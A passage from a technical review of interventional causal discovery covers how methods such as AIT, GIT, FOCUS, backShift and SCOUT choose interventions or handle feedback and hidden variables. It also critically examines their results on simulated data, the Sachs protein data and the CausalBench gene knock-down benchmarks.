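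*Learning Neural Causal Models with Active Interventions* (Scherrer, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2021) replaces the information gain with a simpler score that works with SDI and DCDI. Its method, active intervention targeting (AIT), selects the target whose predicted effects differ most across the learner's candidate graphs.

1. It draws a set of acyclic graphs, 100 in their experiments, from the current beliefs about the arrows.
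2. For each possible target, it simulates the intervention in every one of these graphs, using the learned mechanisms.
3. It measures how far the average values of the other variables differ between graphs, and divides this by how much the samples vary within each graph.
4. It intervenes on the target with the highest ratio.

In the A–B example with one sampled graph in each direction, an intervention that draws A from N(2, 1) gives B a mean of 2 under A → B and 0 under B → A. The squared distances of these means from their average add up to 2. The variance of B is 2 under each graph, or 4 in total, so the score is 2/4 = 0.50. The same intervention on B gives A a mean of 0 under A → B and 1 under B → A, and the score is 0.29. AIT would therefore pick A, the true cause. An intervention on a third variable unconnected to both would score 0.

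AIT's score compares only means, so AIT can miss informative interventions. In the earlier example, raising the variance of A from 1 to 4 revealed the causal direction, but this intervention scores 0 because it leaves every mean at 0.

### How much choosing saves

Scherrer and colleagues compared choosing SDI's intervention targets with AIT and choosing them at random. With five or ten variables and noiseless measurements, SDI recovered every graph under both methods. The results differed at 15 variables, for which the table gives the structural Hamming distance.

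| Graph, 15 variables | Random targets | AIT |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 2 | 0 |
| Random, about 15 arrows | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Random, about 60 arrows | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Full graph, 105 arrows | 24 | 7 |

In the training plots, AIT's errors fall faster than random targeting's, but the paper doesn't report how many interventions this saves. On the Asia and Sachs networks, AIT ended with the same errors as random targeting but reached them sooner.

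The listed settings allow 25 interventions in each of 1,000 rounds, so the random learner targeted each of the 15 variables about 1,700 times, and its errors can't be due to variables it never targeted. Scherrer and colleagues observe that under random targeting, SDI can settle on a wrong belief and hardly ever recover, while AIT keeps returning to doubtful edges. Their results therefore mainly show that choosing targets helps SDI learn, and are much weaker evidence of how many interventions a better algorithm would need.

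Low rates of measurement error increased AIT's advantage over random targeting. In systems of ten binary variables with about 40 arrows, random targeting led to 6.0 errors in the inferred graph when 2% of the recorded values were wrong, and AIT led to none. When 5% were wrong, random targeting led to 27.0 errors and AIT to 18.7. At 10%, both methods did about as badly as guessing a graph with no arrows.

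*Trust Your ∇* (Olko, Zając and colleagues, 2022) makes a harder comparison. Its random learner works through all the variables in random order before repeating any, so it covers 25 variables in 25 interventions, while independent draws would take 95 on average. The paper tests AIT, CBED (a Bayesian method) and its own method, GIT. GIT simulates each intervention and picks the one that would most change the learner's beliefs about the arrows. All of them use ENCO to learn the graph from 5,000 observational samples and repeated batches of 32 interventional ones.

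Combining 12 graphs with two sample budgets gave 24 tests. The table shows how many times each method was the best or statistically tied for best.

| Method | Errors at the end | Errors averaged over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Random order without repeats | 22 | 12 |
| GIT | 17 | 18 |
| AIT | 10 | 6 |
| CBED | 7 | 6 |

By the end, no method had beaten working through the variables in random order. GIT did reach a good graph earlier, especially with the smaller budget of 1,056 interventional samples. Olko and colleagues suspect that AIT and CBED suffer from errors in their estimates of how informative each target is.

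They then raised the batch size to 1,024 samples and ran 25 rounds on six artificial graphs with 25 variables. GIT now recovered all six graphs without error. On five of them it chose each variable exactly once, so it saved no interventions and gained only from their order. That gain ranged from large on the collider, where GIT averaged 5.0 errors over the run and the random order averaged 9.9, to negligible on the full graph, where the averages were 100.9 and 101.1. GIT learned the sixth graph, a chain, after 15 rounds. With unlimited samples and the correct undirected graph, four well-chosen interventions would always be enough for that chain, so a practical learner can need far more than the theoretical minimum.

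The benefit of a better design also depends on sample size. Hauser and Bühlmann repeated their simulations with finite data on systems of 30 variables. With 50 samples per target, random interventions did as well as optimal ones because estimation errors outweighed the differences between designs. With 500, the optimal designs were still not significantly faster at recovering the true graph than random choices that skipped settled variables. With 5,000, they had a visible advantage. When samples are small, collecting more data per intervention may help more than refining the choice of targets.

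### Knowing when to stop

The methods so far run until a budget is spent. *FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, September 2026) instead stops when it reaches a required level of confidence. The user sets a permitted probability of error δ and a precision ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method returns the true graph and estimates every coefficient to within ε.

FOCUS applies to linear Gaussian systems and starts with no data at all. In each round, it takes one sample, either without intervening or after setting one variable to a fixed value. It then does the following:

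1. It fits the most likely graph, coefficients and noise variances to all the samples so far.
2. It finds the closest rival, meaning the model hardest to tell apart from this one that has another graph or a coefficient differing by at least ε.
3. It gives more weight to the interventions that best separate the two, while still trying every option from time to time.
4. It stops if the evidence against even the closest rival exceeds a threshold that depends on δ.

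Xu and Zhang prove that only the two extreme values of each variable are worth using in interventions. In the A–B pair, where the true model is A → B and its rival is B → A, the evidence from one sample is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two models. It is 0 under passive observation, 0.10 when A is set to 0, and 1.10 when A is set to 2, because the models' predictions for B differ more at the larger value.

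They also derive a minimum for any method with the same guarantee. The expected number of samples is at least

(1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ) / C

where C is the rate of evidence against the closest rival under the best possible mix of interventions. Suppose the arrow from A to B has a coefficient of only 0.15, the noise variances are 1, and A can't go beyond 2 in either direction. No option then gives more than 0.045 per sample against the rival without an arrow. Being 95% sure takes at least 59 samples on average, and being 99.5% sure takes at least 116. Cutting the risk of error to a tenth thus only doubles the minimum. The number of samples FOCUS needs also grows in proportion to log(1/δ), though with a larger constant.

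In simulations with five to seven variables, FOCUS learned slightly more slowly at first than random targeting, AIT and CBED, but soon made fewer errors than any of them. The exact version checks every ordering of the variables and every set of parents, so its computing time grows exponentially. Its confidence level depends on assumptions that include known limits on the coefficients and noise variances. If the real system is nonlinear or has a hidden common cause, the stated 95% confidence is no longer guaranteed.

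### Learning how to choose

All these methods pick targets by a fixed rule. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, instead train a small language model to pick them. But ACE is given the causal graph and estimates the mechanisms, so its results don't directly show how many interventions it takes to find the graph's arrows.

In each round, the language model proposes four interventions, each with a target and a value. ACE measures how much each proposal would improve a copy of the current model of the system, carries out the best one, and trains the language model to prefer it to the worst. The training uses only the ranking of the proposals because the size of the improvements falls about 500-fold during learning, while their order stays fairly stable.

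On a system with five variables, ACE had a median total error of 0.61, against 1.99 for a Bayesian design with the same number of interventions. With 30 variables, ACE's average error was 1.95, while choosing targets at random and two other simple rules all ended near 5.8. In the five-variable system, ACE intervened almost entirely on the parents of colliders. This makes sense when the graph is known, because learning how two causes combine requires varying both, and a hard intervention on the effect hides its mechanism.

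The comparison probably makes ACE look more efficient than it is. ACE ranks its four proposals by running each one on the real system and giving the resulting data to the copy. This is easy in a simulator, but a laboratory would have to carry out four experiments for every one included in ACE's count.

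## What if the system has feedback, or its variables are not observed directly?

Most of the results so far assume that no path of arrows leads back to its start and that the learner measures the variables directly. Real systems often violate these assumptions. Genes regulate one another in loops, some cells die before anyone can measure them, and a camera records pixels rather than the positions of objects.

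### What a sample means when there is feedback

Suppose A and B drive each other:

A := B/2 + N_A
B := A/2 + N_B

Both noise terms have variance 1. A and B depend on each other, so we can't generate a row of values by working through the variables in causal order. Instead, we draw the noise once and apply both rules repeatedly until the values settle at an equilibrium, which is the sample. If N_A is 1, N_B is 0 and both variables start at 0, the pair (A, B) moves through (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (1.25, 0.5) and (1.25, 0.625) towards (4/3, 2/3). If both coefficients were 2, the values would grow without limit and never reach an equilibrium.

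The joint distribution is no longer the product of the mechanisms. Here that product is

(1/2π) exp(−½ [(a − b/2)² + (b − a/2)²])

which adds up to 4/3 over all values of a and b, although probabilities must add up to 1. The true density is 3/4 of the product. The correction factor, 1 − ½ × ½ = 3/4, is the determinant of the matrix that converts values of A and B back into noise. In an acyclic system this determinant is always 1, which is why the plain product works there.

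Feedback also undermines the test for invariance. In equilibrium, B given A follows N(4A/5, 4/5), while B's mechanism is N(A/2, 1). If an intervention raises the variance of N_A to 4, the regression slope of B on A falls from 4/5 to 10/17, even though B's mechanism has not changed. A learner that assumed an acyclic graph would wrongly list B as a target of the intervention.

With feedback, the usual rules for reading independences off a graph can fail. Suppose X influences A, Y influences B, and A and B influence each other. By the usual rules, X and Y are independent given A and B, and in linear systems they are. But if the coefficient of B in A's rule is X/2 and the coefficient of A in B's rule is Y/2, the correction factor becomes 1 − XY/4, which makes X and Y dependent given A and B. In 2017, Forré and Mooij proposed a more cautious rule, σ-separation. Under this rule, conditioning on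 the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path only if an arrow on the path leads from that variable to one outside its loop.

### Linear feedback and random shifts

*backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) recovers linear systems with feedback from interventions whose targets are unknown. Each intervention adds independent random shifts to one or more variables and leaves all the coefficients unchanged. For example, raising the variance of N_A from 1 to 4 is equivalent to adding a shift with variance 3.

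Let α be the effect of A on B, and β the effect of B on A. The learner subtracts the covariances in one dataset from those in another. Call the change in A's variance v_A, the change in B's variance v_B, and the change in their covariance c. The quantities A − βB and B − αA contain only noise and shifts. Because shifts at different variables are uncorrelated, the covariance of these two quantities can't change, so

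α v_A + β v_B = (1 + αβ) c

Two datasets are not enough, because comparing them gives one equation with two unknowns, α and β. Suppose the learner has a baseline dataset and data from two interventions on the loop above, one that shifts A with variance 3 and one that does the same to B. The first intervention gives v_A = 16/3, v_B = 4/3 and c = 8/3. The second swaps v_A and v_B. Solving the two equations gives either α = β = 1/2 or α = β = 2. The solution α = β = 2 is the true system with each rule rearranged to solve for the other variable. backShift rules it out by requiring that the coefficients around any loop multiply to less than 1 in absolute value.

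A hidden common cause of A and B adds the same amount to the covariances in every dataset, so subtraction removes its contribution. This is a considerable advantage over methods that assume causal sufficiency.

In larger systems, backShift looks for a single coefficient matrix that explains the changes in all the datasets, then uses it to calculate the targets and strength of each shift. If no matrix fits, the interventions were probably not pure shifts, and one of them may have changed a coefficient.

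The coefficients are identifiable exactly when no two variables' shift variances stay in the same proportion across all the datasets. Three datasets can therefore be enough for any number of variables, if the interventions shift every variable by varying amounts. A variable that is never shifted violates the condition, so a learner that can intervene on only one variable at a time must intervene on every variable.

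In simulations with ten datasets and no hidden variables, backShift found the correct graph with either 1,000 or 10,000 samples. Hidden variables led to two false arrows, which disappeared when the interventions were stronger. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also applied the method to daily returns of three stock indices from 2000 to 2012, treating successive periods as different datasets. It found the largest shifts in technology stocks during the dot-com crash, in American stocks during the 2008 crisis, and in European stocks in August 2011. These results are plausible, but the markets' true graph is unknown, so this is weaker evidence than the simulations.

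### Nonlinear feedback

*SCOUT*, published in May 2026, extends this approach to nonlinear mechanisms and to interventions that change a mechanism in other ways. It uses the same kind of score and masks as DCDI. The main difference is the density, which includes the correction for feedback:

p(x) = p_noise(x − f(x)) × |det(I − J(x))|

Here f contains all the mechanisms without their noise, and J(x) is the matrix of their slopes at x. In a nonlinear system, the correction varies with x.

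SCOUT evaluates this density with normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks that turn a complicated distribution into a simple one. The first flow converts the observed values into noise. The second converts each noise term into a standard normal variable, so the noise can follow almost any distribution.

To guarantee a single equilibrium, SCOUT keeps f contractive, meaning that applying it always brings two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. The A–B loop is contractive because it halves every distance. Contraction also makes the determinant easier to calculate, since

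log |det(I − J)| = −[trace(J) + trace(J²)/2 + trace(J³)/3 + …]

For the A–B loop, the first two nonzero terms sum to −0.281, and the exact value is log(3/4) = −0.288. DCDI forces traces like these to zero to exclude loops, while SCOUT uses them to correct the density.

The consistency theorem extends DCDI's guarantee to systems with feedback. With unlimited samples, the highest-scoring solution has exactly the true intervention targets and a graph in the true interventional equivalence class. The theorem assumes that there are no hidden common causes, the noise is additive, and every intervention leaves the system with a unique equilibrium. It also requires a version of faithfulness based on σ-separation, and the same conditions on the densities and the model's flexibility as DCDI's theorem.

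The theorem's guarantee about the graph is limited because σ-separation never separates two variables in the same loop. The loop A → B → C → A is therefore in the same equivalence class as a graph with arrows in both directions between every pair.

Its claim about the targets, however, is too strong. Suppose a single intervention on the A–B loop raises the variance of N_A to 4. The true explanation needs two arrows and one target. The acyclic graph A → B fits the samples equally well with one arrow and both variables as targets, so the scores tie if the penalties for an arrow and a target are equal. The proof fails in this case because it assumes that a wrong list of targets always implies different independences, which is not true inside a loop. A second intervention, on B, breaks the tie, because the acyclic explanation then needs four targets and the loop needs only two.

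The main simulations did include an intervention on every variable. They used random cyclic graphs with ten variables and 1,000 samples per intervention. The interventions shifted the target's noise by a constant, scaled that noise, or reversed the sign of the target's mechanism. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for the targets, where 1 is perfect. Each range covers three noise distributions.

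| Intervention | SCOUT | backShift |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | 1.00 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Scaled noise | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversed mechanism | 0.26–0.61 | 0.26–0.42 |

SCOUT recovered the graph almost perfectly in every setting except reversed mechanisms with Gaussian noise. When given the intervention targets, it succeeded in that setting too, so the difficulty was in finding them. Reversing a mechanism changes the distribution less than the other two interventions do.

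With constant shifts, SCOUT still found all the targets in systems of 70 variables, where backShift scored 0.03 or less. These systems were contractive, as SCOUT requires, but also nonlinear, and backShift assumes linearity. SCOUT's target score fell to between 0.85 and 0.92 when an intervention could have up to five targets.

### Selection after the intervention

Two variables can also appear to drive each other when neither affects the other. Suppose two genes are each active in half of all cells, independently, and a cell dies unless at least one of them is active. Among the surviving cells, each gene is active in 2/3. An edit then reduces the share of all cells with gene 1 active from 1/2 to 1/4, before any die. More cells now need gene 2 to survive, so the share of survivors with gene 2 active rises from 2/3 to 4/5. The same edit to gene 2 would raise the share of survivors with gene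 1 active by the same amount.

Hou, Park and Li (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, detect selection by finding pairs of variables where intervening on either one shifts the other. They infer that both variables influence which samples survive. A feedback loop would produce the same pattern, so the rule is valid only in acyclic systems. They assume that each intervention has one known target, but they allow hidden common causes as well as selection.

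Intervening on every variable is provably enough to identify the target graph, and some systems require it. Without selection or hidden common causes, N − 1 single-target experiments are enough for N variables. Under these conditions, if intervening on gene 1 shifts gene 2, gene 1 must influence gene 2.

With selection, that conclusion no longer follows. In the example, gene 2 is active in half of the survivors with gene 1 active and in all the survivors with gene 1 inactive, both before and during the edit to gene 1. The samples therefore look the same as they would if gene 1 regulated gene 2. Only an edit to gene 2 can distinguish the two explanations, because it changes how often gene 1 is active among the survivors if there is selection, but not if gene 1 regulates gene 2. Hou and colleagues prove the same for N variables that all affect survival. If the learner never intervenes on one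 of them, that variable could instead be an effect of all the others and have no influence on survival.

The recovered graph also says less than an ordinary causal graph, because its edges have different meanings:

- X — Y means that both variables influence selection.
- X ↔ Y means that neither influences the other or selection, and that hidden common causes connect them.
- X → Y means that Y influences neither X nor selection, while X influences Y, selection, or both.

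An arrow can therefore appear between two variables even when the first has no effect on the second, for example if they share a hidden cause and the first also affects survival.

Intervening on every variable greatly reduces the computation. The learner first tests which interventions shift each variable, then uses the results to choose what to condition on when it tests each pair of variables. For N variables, it needs at most 2.5 × N² tests, or 25,000 for 100 variables, whereas earlier algorithms for this setting can require exponentially many.

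### When the learner sees only mixtures

Causal representation learning deals with systems whose variables the learner can't measure separately. Each sensor records a mixture of the hidden variables, so the learner has to recover the variables as well as the arrows between them. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that the learner must work out which hidden variables the observations can distinguish before it can determine which one causes another.

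Suppose A causes B, with B equal to A plus independent noise, and two sensors record A + B and A − B. The learner could define its variables as either A and B or A and C = B − A. A and C are independent, so the second choice gives a graph with no arrow. Both descriptions perfectly fit samples taken without intervention. An intervention that raises the variance of A doesn't distinguish them, because it changes only the mechanism of A under either description. The learner also needs an intervention on B before it can identify B.

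According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that one hard intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the variables and the graph of a linear system whose sensors record linear mixtures of those variables. They also proved that, in the worst case, all of these interventions are necessary.

The learner can recover the hidden variables only up to relabelling and rescaling. The sensor readings don't determine which variable to call the first, or whether to measure a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Unknown targets are therefore less of a problem when every intervention has a single target, because the learner can name each variable after an intervention that targets it. It only has to know which interventions share a target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that knowing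 this is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling.

Soft interventions leave more ambiguity than hard ones. Suppose an intervention on B reduces A's effect on it from 1 to 1/2. The learner could replace B with B + kA for any number k. A's effect on this new variable is 1 + k before the intervention and 1/2 + k during it, so the intervention still changes only one mechanism. The two effects can't both be zero, so the arrow from A remains for any k, but the learner can't determine how much of A it has mixed into B. A hard intervention removes this ambiguity because it makes B independent of A, and B + kA is then independent of A only if k is 0.

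With soft interventions, the learner recovers each variable only up to a mixture with its ancestors, the variables that have a path of arrows leading to it. In the chain A → B → C, it can't distinguish C from C + kA, so it learns that A is an ancestor of C but not whether A also influences C directly.

Pixels are a harder case because they are not linear mixtures of object positions. One hard intervention per hidden variable is still enough if the hidden system is linear and Gaussian. For general mechanisms, the known guarantees use two different hard interventions on each variable.

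### Several unknown targets at once

In *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) allow each intervention to target any number of hidden variables, without telling the learner which. They show that the guarantees are the same as when each intervention targets a single variable. If the observations are linear mixtures of the hidden variables, hard interventions identify those variables up to relabelling and rescaling, and soft interventions identify them up to mixing with their ancestors. To recover the exact graph from hard interventions, they also assume additive noise and a form of faithfulness.

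The method works because the effects of several targets add up. Dividing the density during an intervention by the density before it cancels every mechanism except the targets', as in Tian and Pearl's proof, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term for each target. Suppose three interventions target variables 1 and 2, variables 1 and 3, and variables 2 and 3. Adding the first two sums, subtracting the third and halving the result leaves only the term for variable 1, which is what an intervention on variable 1 alone would have given.

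For n hidden variables, this requires samples from the undisturbed system and n interventions whose target lists are linearly independent. That means that if we write each list as a row of zeros and ones, no row is a weighted sum of the others. It also requires each variable to change in the same way every time an intervention targets it. If an edit silenced a gene completely in one experiment and only partly in another, the terms would not cancel.

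The learner doesn't know the target lists, so it must search for combinations that isolate single variables, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially. Varici and colleagues tested the method on linear Gaussian systems with 100,000 samples from each experiment. With hard interventions, four hidden variables and ten sensors, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.98 with the true ones, and the graphs averaged 0.75 errors each. With eight hidden variables, the correlation was still 0.87, but the graphs, which have 14 arrows on average, averaged 9.7 errors each.

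### Fewer interventions than variables

When the learner can see the variables and choose several targets at once, the number of interventions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) proves that the same is true for d hidden variables with unknown targets, under stronger assumptions. For every pair of variables, one intervention must target the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Four interventions are enough for six variables if each variable is a target of a different pair of interventions, and thirteen are enough for 1,000 variables. If each intervention had only one target, the number needed would grow in proportion to d.

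The interventions must also hold their targets at a fixed value. A fixed variable adds no variation to the sensor readings, so they vary only in directions that belong to the other variables. In the example with six variables, the variable targeted by interventions 1 and 2 is the only one that varies during both 3 and 4, so the only direction of variation common to those two datasets belongs to it. Repeating this for each variable shows how the sensors mix the variables. The learner can also work out each intervention's targets by counting how many directions different sets of experiments have in common.

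Lee and colleagues find the arrows using undisturbed samples at two noise levels. Each variable's noise variance must change by a different factor, while the coefficients stay the same. Gamella and colleagues make a similar assumption about fixed coefficients for visible variables.

The result requires interventions that hold their targets fixed. Varici and colleagues prove that the same pattern of targets is not enough if the interventions randomise the targets instead, because a randomised variable still contributes to the variation in the sensors. Lee and colleagues also assume that the hidden system and the mixing are linear and that the sensors add no noise. Knocking out several genes at once might come close to holding them fixed, but measurements of gene activity are noisy.

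The method can need many samples even when it needs few interventions. The smallest coefficient it is guaranteed to detect is proportional to d, the number of hidden variables, and inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, up to a logarithmic factor. Doubling d therefore requires about four times as many samples for the same guarantee.

Even a learner that can set every visible input exactly cannot discover some hidden structure. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems with inputs x, y and z. The first adds y and z, then multiplies the sum by x to get x(y + z). The second does two multiplications and adds the products to get xy + xz. The outputs agree for every choice of inputs, so a learner that cannot see the intermediate results could distinguish the systems only by changing the value of x that one multiplication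 receives. With x = 2 and y = z = 1, both systems return 4. If one multiplication receives 3 instead of 2, the first system returns 6 and the second returns 5.

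## How well do these methods recover the graphs of real systems?

Almost all scores so far come from simulators, where the true graph is known and each intervention does exactly what the program specifies. Researchers have also tried the methods on real systems, with poor results for proteins in immune cells, results that are hard to interpret for genes in cultured cells, and good results for a device that produces and measures light.

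### What simulations can hide

In simulated data, the variances of the variables can reveal their causal order. In the chain A → B → C from earlier, each variable adds noise to the one before it, so the variances grow from 1 to 2 to 3. A learner could sort the variables by variance and then regress each one on those before it. C would get a coefficient of 1 on B and 0 on A, and the learner would have the exact graph without any intervention. But the order depends on the units. If C were a length recorded in metres instead of centimetres, its variance would fall from 3 to 0.0003, and it would come first.

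Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods based on continuous optimisation, such as gradient descent, can be sensitive to the pattern of variances. These methods may therefore score well on simulated data partly because of this pattern. Some researchers rescale their simulated systems so that the variables have comparable variances, as in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016), which introduced JCI.

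*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) notes that simulated data also usually match the assumptions of the method being tested, and that no simulator includes complications its designers didn't think of.

The JCI paper shows that one wrong assumption about interventions can greatly worsen a method's results. Its simulated systems had four variables and hidden common causes, and each intervention added a constant to its target. A method that was given the true targets but assumed hard interventions did badly on nearly every task. The JCI version of the same method, which had to infer the targets, was far more precise. When the interventions were hard, the original method did best.

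Testing on a simulator that someone else built for another purpose is a partial remedy. *SCOUT* reports a test on SERGIO, which simulates gene activity in single cells. The test system had ten genes and could contain feedback loops. Each gene was knocked out in turn, with 1,000 cells per knockout. SCOUT identified which gene each knockout targeted almost perfectly, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.98, against 0.43 for backShift. It recovered the graph better than the other methods but not perfectly, probably because it assumes that mechanisms are contractive and SERGIO's may not be.

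### Proteins in immune cells

The standard laboratory test uses data that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. They measured 11 proteins and phospholipids in individual human T cells, a type of immune cell. *Multi-Domain Sampling With Applications to Structural Inference of Bayesian Networks* (2011) describes nine experimental conditions, each of which activated a particular molecule, inhibited one, or activated the whole signalling pathway.

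Brouillard and colleagues used 5,846 of these measurements. The observational dataset contained 1,755 of them, and the other 4,091 came from five experiments with one listed target each. The chemicals were an Akt inhibitor, Gö 6976 against PKC, psitectorigenin against PIP2, U0126 against Mek, and LY294002 against PIP3.

The targets are less certain than this list suggests. U0126 stops Mek from activating Erk, but the instrument measures how much Mek is in its activated form, not how well Mek activates Erk. The drug may therefore change Erk's mechanism in the causal graph rather than Mek's. LY294002 blocks an unmeasured enzyme that converts PIP2 into PIP3, so it could directly affect both. The baseline cells had also been disturbed, by chemicals that stimulate their receptors.

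When the listed targets may be wrong, it makes sense to use a method that infers them, such as UT-IGSP. On these data, UT-IGSP did about as well without a list of targets as with one, and about as well as IGSP, the related algorithm for known targets. Perhaps the chemicals had few side effects and UT-IGSP could infer the targets from the data, or perhaps the list wasn't much use in the first place.

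The table compares five methods that received the listed targets. The reference network has 17 arrows. CAM assumes additive noise. The PACER results come from Viñas Torné and colleagues.

| Method | Correct | Reversed | Missing | Extra | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGSP | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| PACER | 10 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 19 |
| DCDI, with normalizing flows | 6 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 33 |
| CAM | 12 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 35 |
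| DCDI, Gaussian | 6 | 9 | 2 | 25 | 36 |

A graph with no arrows would have an SHD of 17, better than any of these. By contrast, ENCO made no errors on data simulated from a version of this network. The lowest SHD that Viñas Torné and colleagues list is 16, which DAG-no-tears achieved on observational samples alone by drawing only six arrows, two of them correct. Methods that draw few arrows tend to get better SHDs here, so the separate columns are more informative than the total.

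Interventions are supposed to show which way each arrow points, but IGSP and both versions of DCDI did no better than chance at this. Among the pairs that each method correctly joined, IGSP got the direction right for 4 of 11 and both versions of DCDI for 6 of 15. CAM got 12 of 16 right and PACER 10 of 12. But PACER had already got 9 of 12 right from observational samples alone, so the interventions added little to its graph.

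The interventional samples helped more with predicting effects. The structural intervention distance (SID) counts the ordered pairs of variables (X, Y) for which a learned graph implies the wrong effect on Y of intervening on X. Adding the interventional samples lowered PACER's SID from 42 to 31, out of 110 pairs. CAM had the lowest SID in the table, 20, despite its 30 extra arrows. An extra arrow often does no harm to these predictions because its estimated strength can be close to zero, whereas a reversed arrow makes an effect look like a cause. The SID checks the predictions only against the reference network, not against new experiments.

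Brouillard and colleagues note that some experts have challenged the reference network, that feedback is common in cell signalling, that hidden common causes may be present, and that the chemicals may be less specific than listed. Versions of the network also differ. The one in the 2011 paper has 20 arrows, 18 of them well established and two from more recent experiments. A learner that matched one version perfectly would therefore make at least three errors on the other.

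One of PACER's supposed errors is an arrow from Raf to Erk. The reference graph has only the indirect route Raf → Mek → Erk, but Viñas Torné and colleagues point to evidence of feedback from Erk to Raf. An acyclic graph that contains the indirect route can't also include Erk → Raf, because that would close a loop. The arrow from Raf to Erk may be the closest such a graph can come to representing that feedback.

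Some assumptions did hold. Each chemical was applied to a separate portion of cells, so the interventions did not accumulate. There were also hundreds of cells for each of only 11 variables, so small samples alone are unlikely to explain the failures. But the reference graph is disputed, so nobody can say how many of the errors come from the algorithms.

### Gene knock-downs in single cells

CausalBench uses much larger experiments, so it doesn't have to rely on a single reference network. Its data come from two human cell lines, K562 and RPE1, in which biologists used a form of CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene at a time and then measured gene activity in each cell.

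| Cell line | Cells | Undisturbed cells | Genes knocked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | 162,751 | 10,691 | 622 |
| RPE1 | 162,733 | 11,485 | 383 |

In this test, the methods receive the target of each knock-down. Chevalley and colleagues kept only knock-downs that clearly worked. Each had to change the activity of at least 50 genes and, where they could measure it, reduce the target's own activity by at least 30%. They also removed individual cells in which the target's activity was above the 10th percentile for undisturbed cells.

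This filtering makes the interventions stronger, but it could create false arrows. A knocked-down target typically still depends on its regulators, so a cell is more likely to pass the filter if an activating regulator happens to be low. That regulator will then look less active in the remaining cells than in undisturbed ones, as though the knock-down had affected it.

Chevalley and colleagues list other ways that cells violate the usual assumptions. Genes form feedback loops, neighbouring cells may influence one another, and many genes have zero measured activity in most cells. Cells also differ in their stage of growth and division, which can be a hidden common cause of many genes' activity.

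Since the true graph is unknown, CausalBench compares the learned arrows with biological databases and with the knock-down data. One of its statistical measures, the mean Wasserstein distance, is how far knocking down A shifts the distribution of B, averaged over all learned arrows A → B. It should be high. The other, the false omission rate, estimates how often knocking down one gene affects the other in pairs that the graph leaves unconnected, and it should be low.

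Both measures use only shifts, so neither distinguishes a direct influence from an indirect one. In the chain A → B → C, a false arrow A → C can score as well as the true arrow A → B.

In the first evaluation, methods that used interventions did not outperform methods that used only observational samples, and methods based on causal theory did no better than others. The interventional methods should have had an advantage, because CausalBench holds out 20% of the cells from each knock-down rather than whole knock-downs, so every knock-down also appears in the training data. A learner could do well on the Wasserstein measure by listing the genes whose expression changed most in the training cells, without working out a causal graph.

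Viñas Torné and colleagues reran many of the methods in 2026. GES is the observational counterpart of GIES, and "sort and regress" is the variance trick described above. The exact version of PACER uses a formula instead of sampling graphs.

| Method | Uses interventions | RPE1: Wasserstein | RPE1: omission rate | K562: Wasserstein | K562: omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | No | 0.145 | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.192 |
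| GIES | Yes | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.184 |
| Sort and regress | No | 0.157 | 0.110 | 0.161 | 0.172 |
| DCDI, Gaussian | Yes | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| PACER, exact | Yes | 0.203 | 0.146 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| PACER, exact, with prior knowledge | Yes | 0.213 | 0.148 | 0.183 | 0.190 |

GES and GIES give the cleanest comparison because they search in much the same way. Adding interventions did not improve the Wasserstein distance on either cell line and lowered the omission rate only slightly. DCDI and PACER had an advantage on the Wasserstein distance, especially on RPE1, so the original finding no longer holds for every method. But sorting by variance had the lowest omission rate on both cell lines and took less than six minutes. A rule that uses no interventions and tests no independences should not do best on the omission rate if that measure is a good guide to causal structure.

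In the last row, PACER uses the prior knowledge that only transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, can have outgoing arrows. This constraint raised its Wasserstein distance (higher is better) on both cell lines, but it also raised its omission rate. A method can increase its Wasserstein distance by reporting only strong effects, but it may then omit more of the weaker ones.

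The number of genes explains part of the weak performance. CausalBench runs GES and GIES on groups of 30 genes and DCDI on groups of 50, then merges the results. With 600 genes in groups of 50, a method never considers about 92% of the pairs. Genes outside a group can also act as hidden common causes of genes within it, even though the experiment measured them. PACER handles all the genes together, and its exact version took about a minute on K562, while DCDI took nearly six hours.

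### Predicting cells and predicting interventions

When the true graph is unknown, researchers can also test a model by how well it predicts new data. *SCOUT* does this with Perturb-CITE-seq, a set of 218,331 melanoma cells under three conditions: untreated, grown with other cells, and exposed to the immune signal interferon gamma. The test covers 61 of about 20,000 genes, with an intervention on each, and SCOUT did not receive the intervention targets.

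In all three conditions, SCOUT gave the held-out cells a higher likelihood than the comparison methods did, but its mean absolute error was only competitive. The paper credits the higher likelihood to SCOUT's flexible treatment of noise, which can improve a model's fit even if the arrows are no more accurate. The paper does not report how many of the 61 intended targets SCOUT identified, although the experimenters' records would allow this check.

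The test cells seem to come from interventions that were also in the training data, although the paper calls this a test on unseen interventions. It describes training on interventions on all 61 genes and splitting the data into 90% for training and 10% for testing. Predicting another cell from an intervention in the training data is much easier than predicting the effects of a new intervention.

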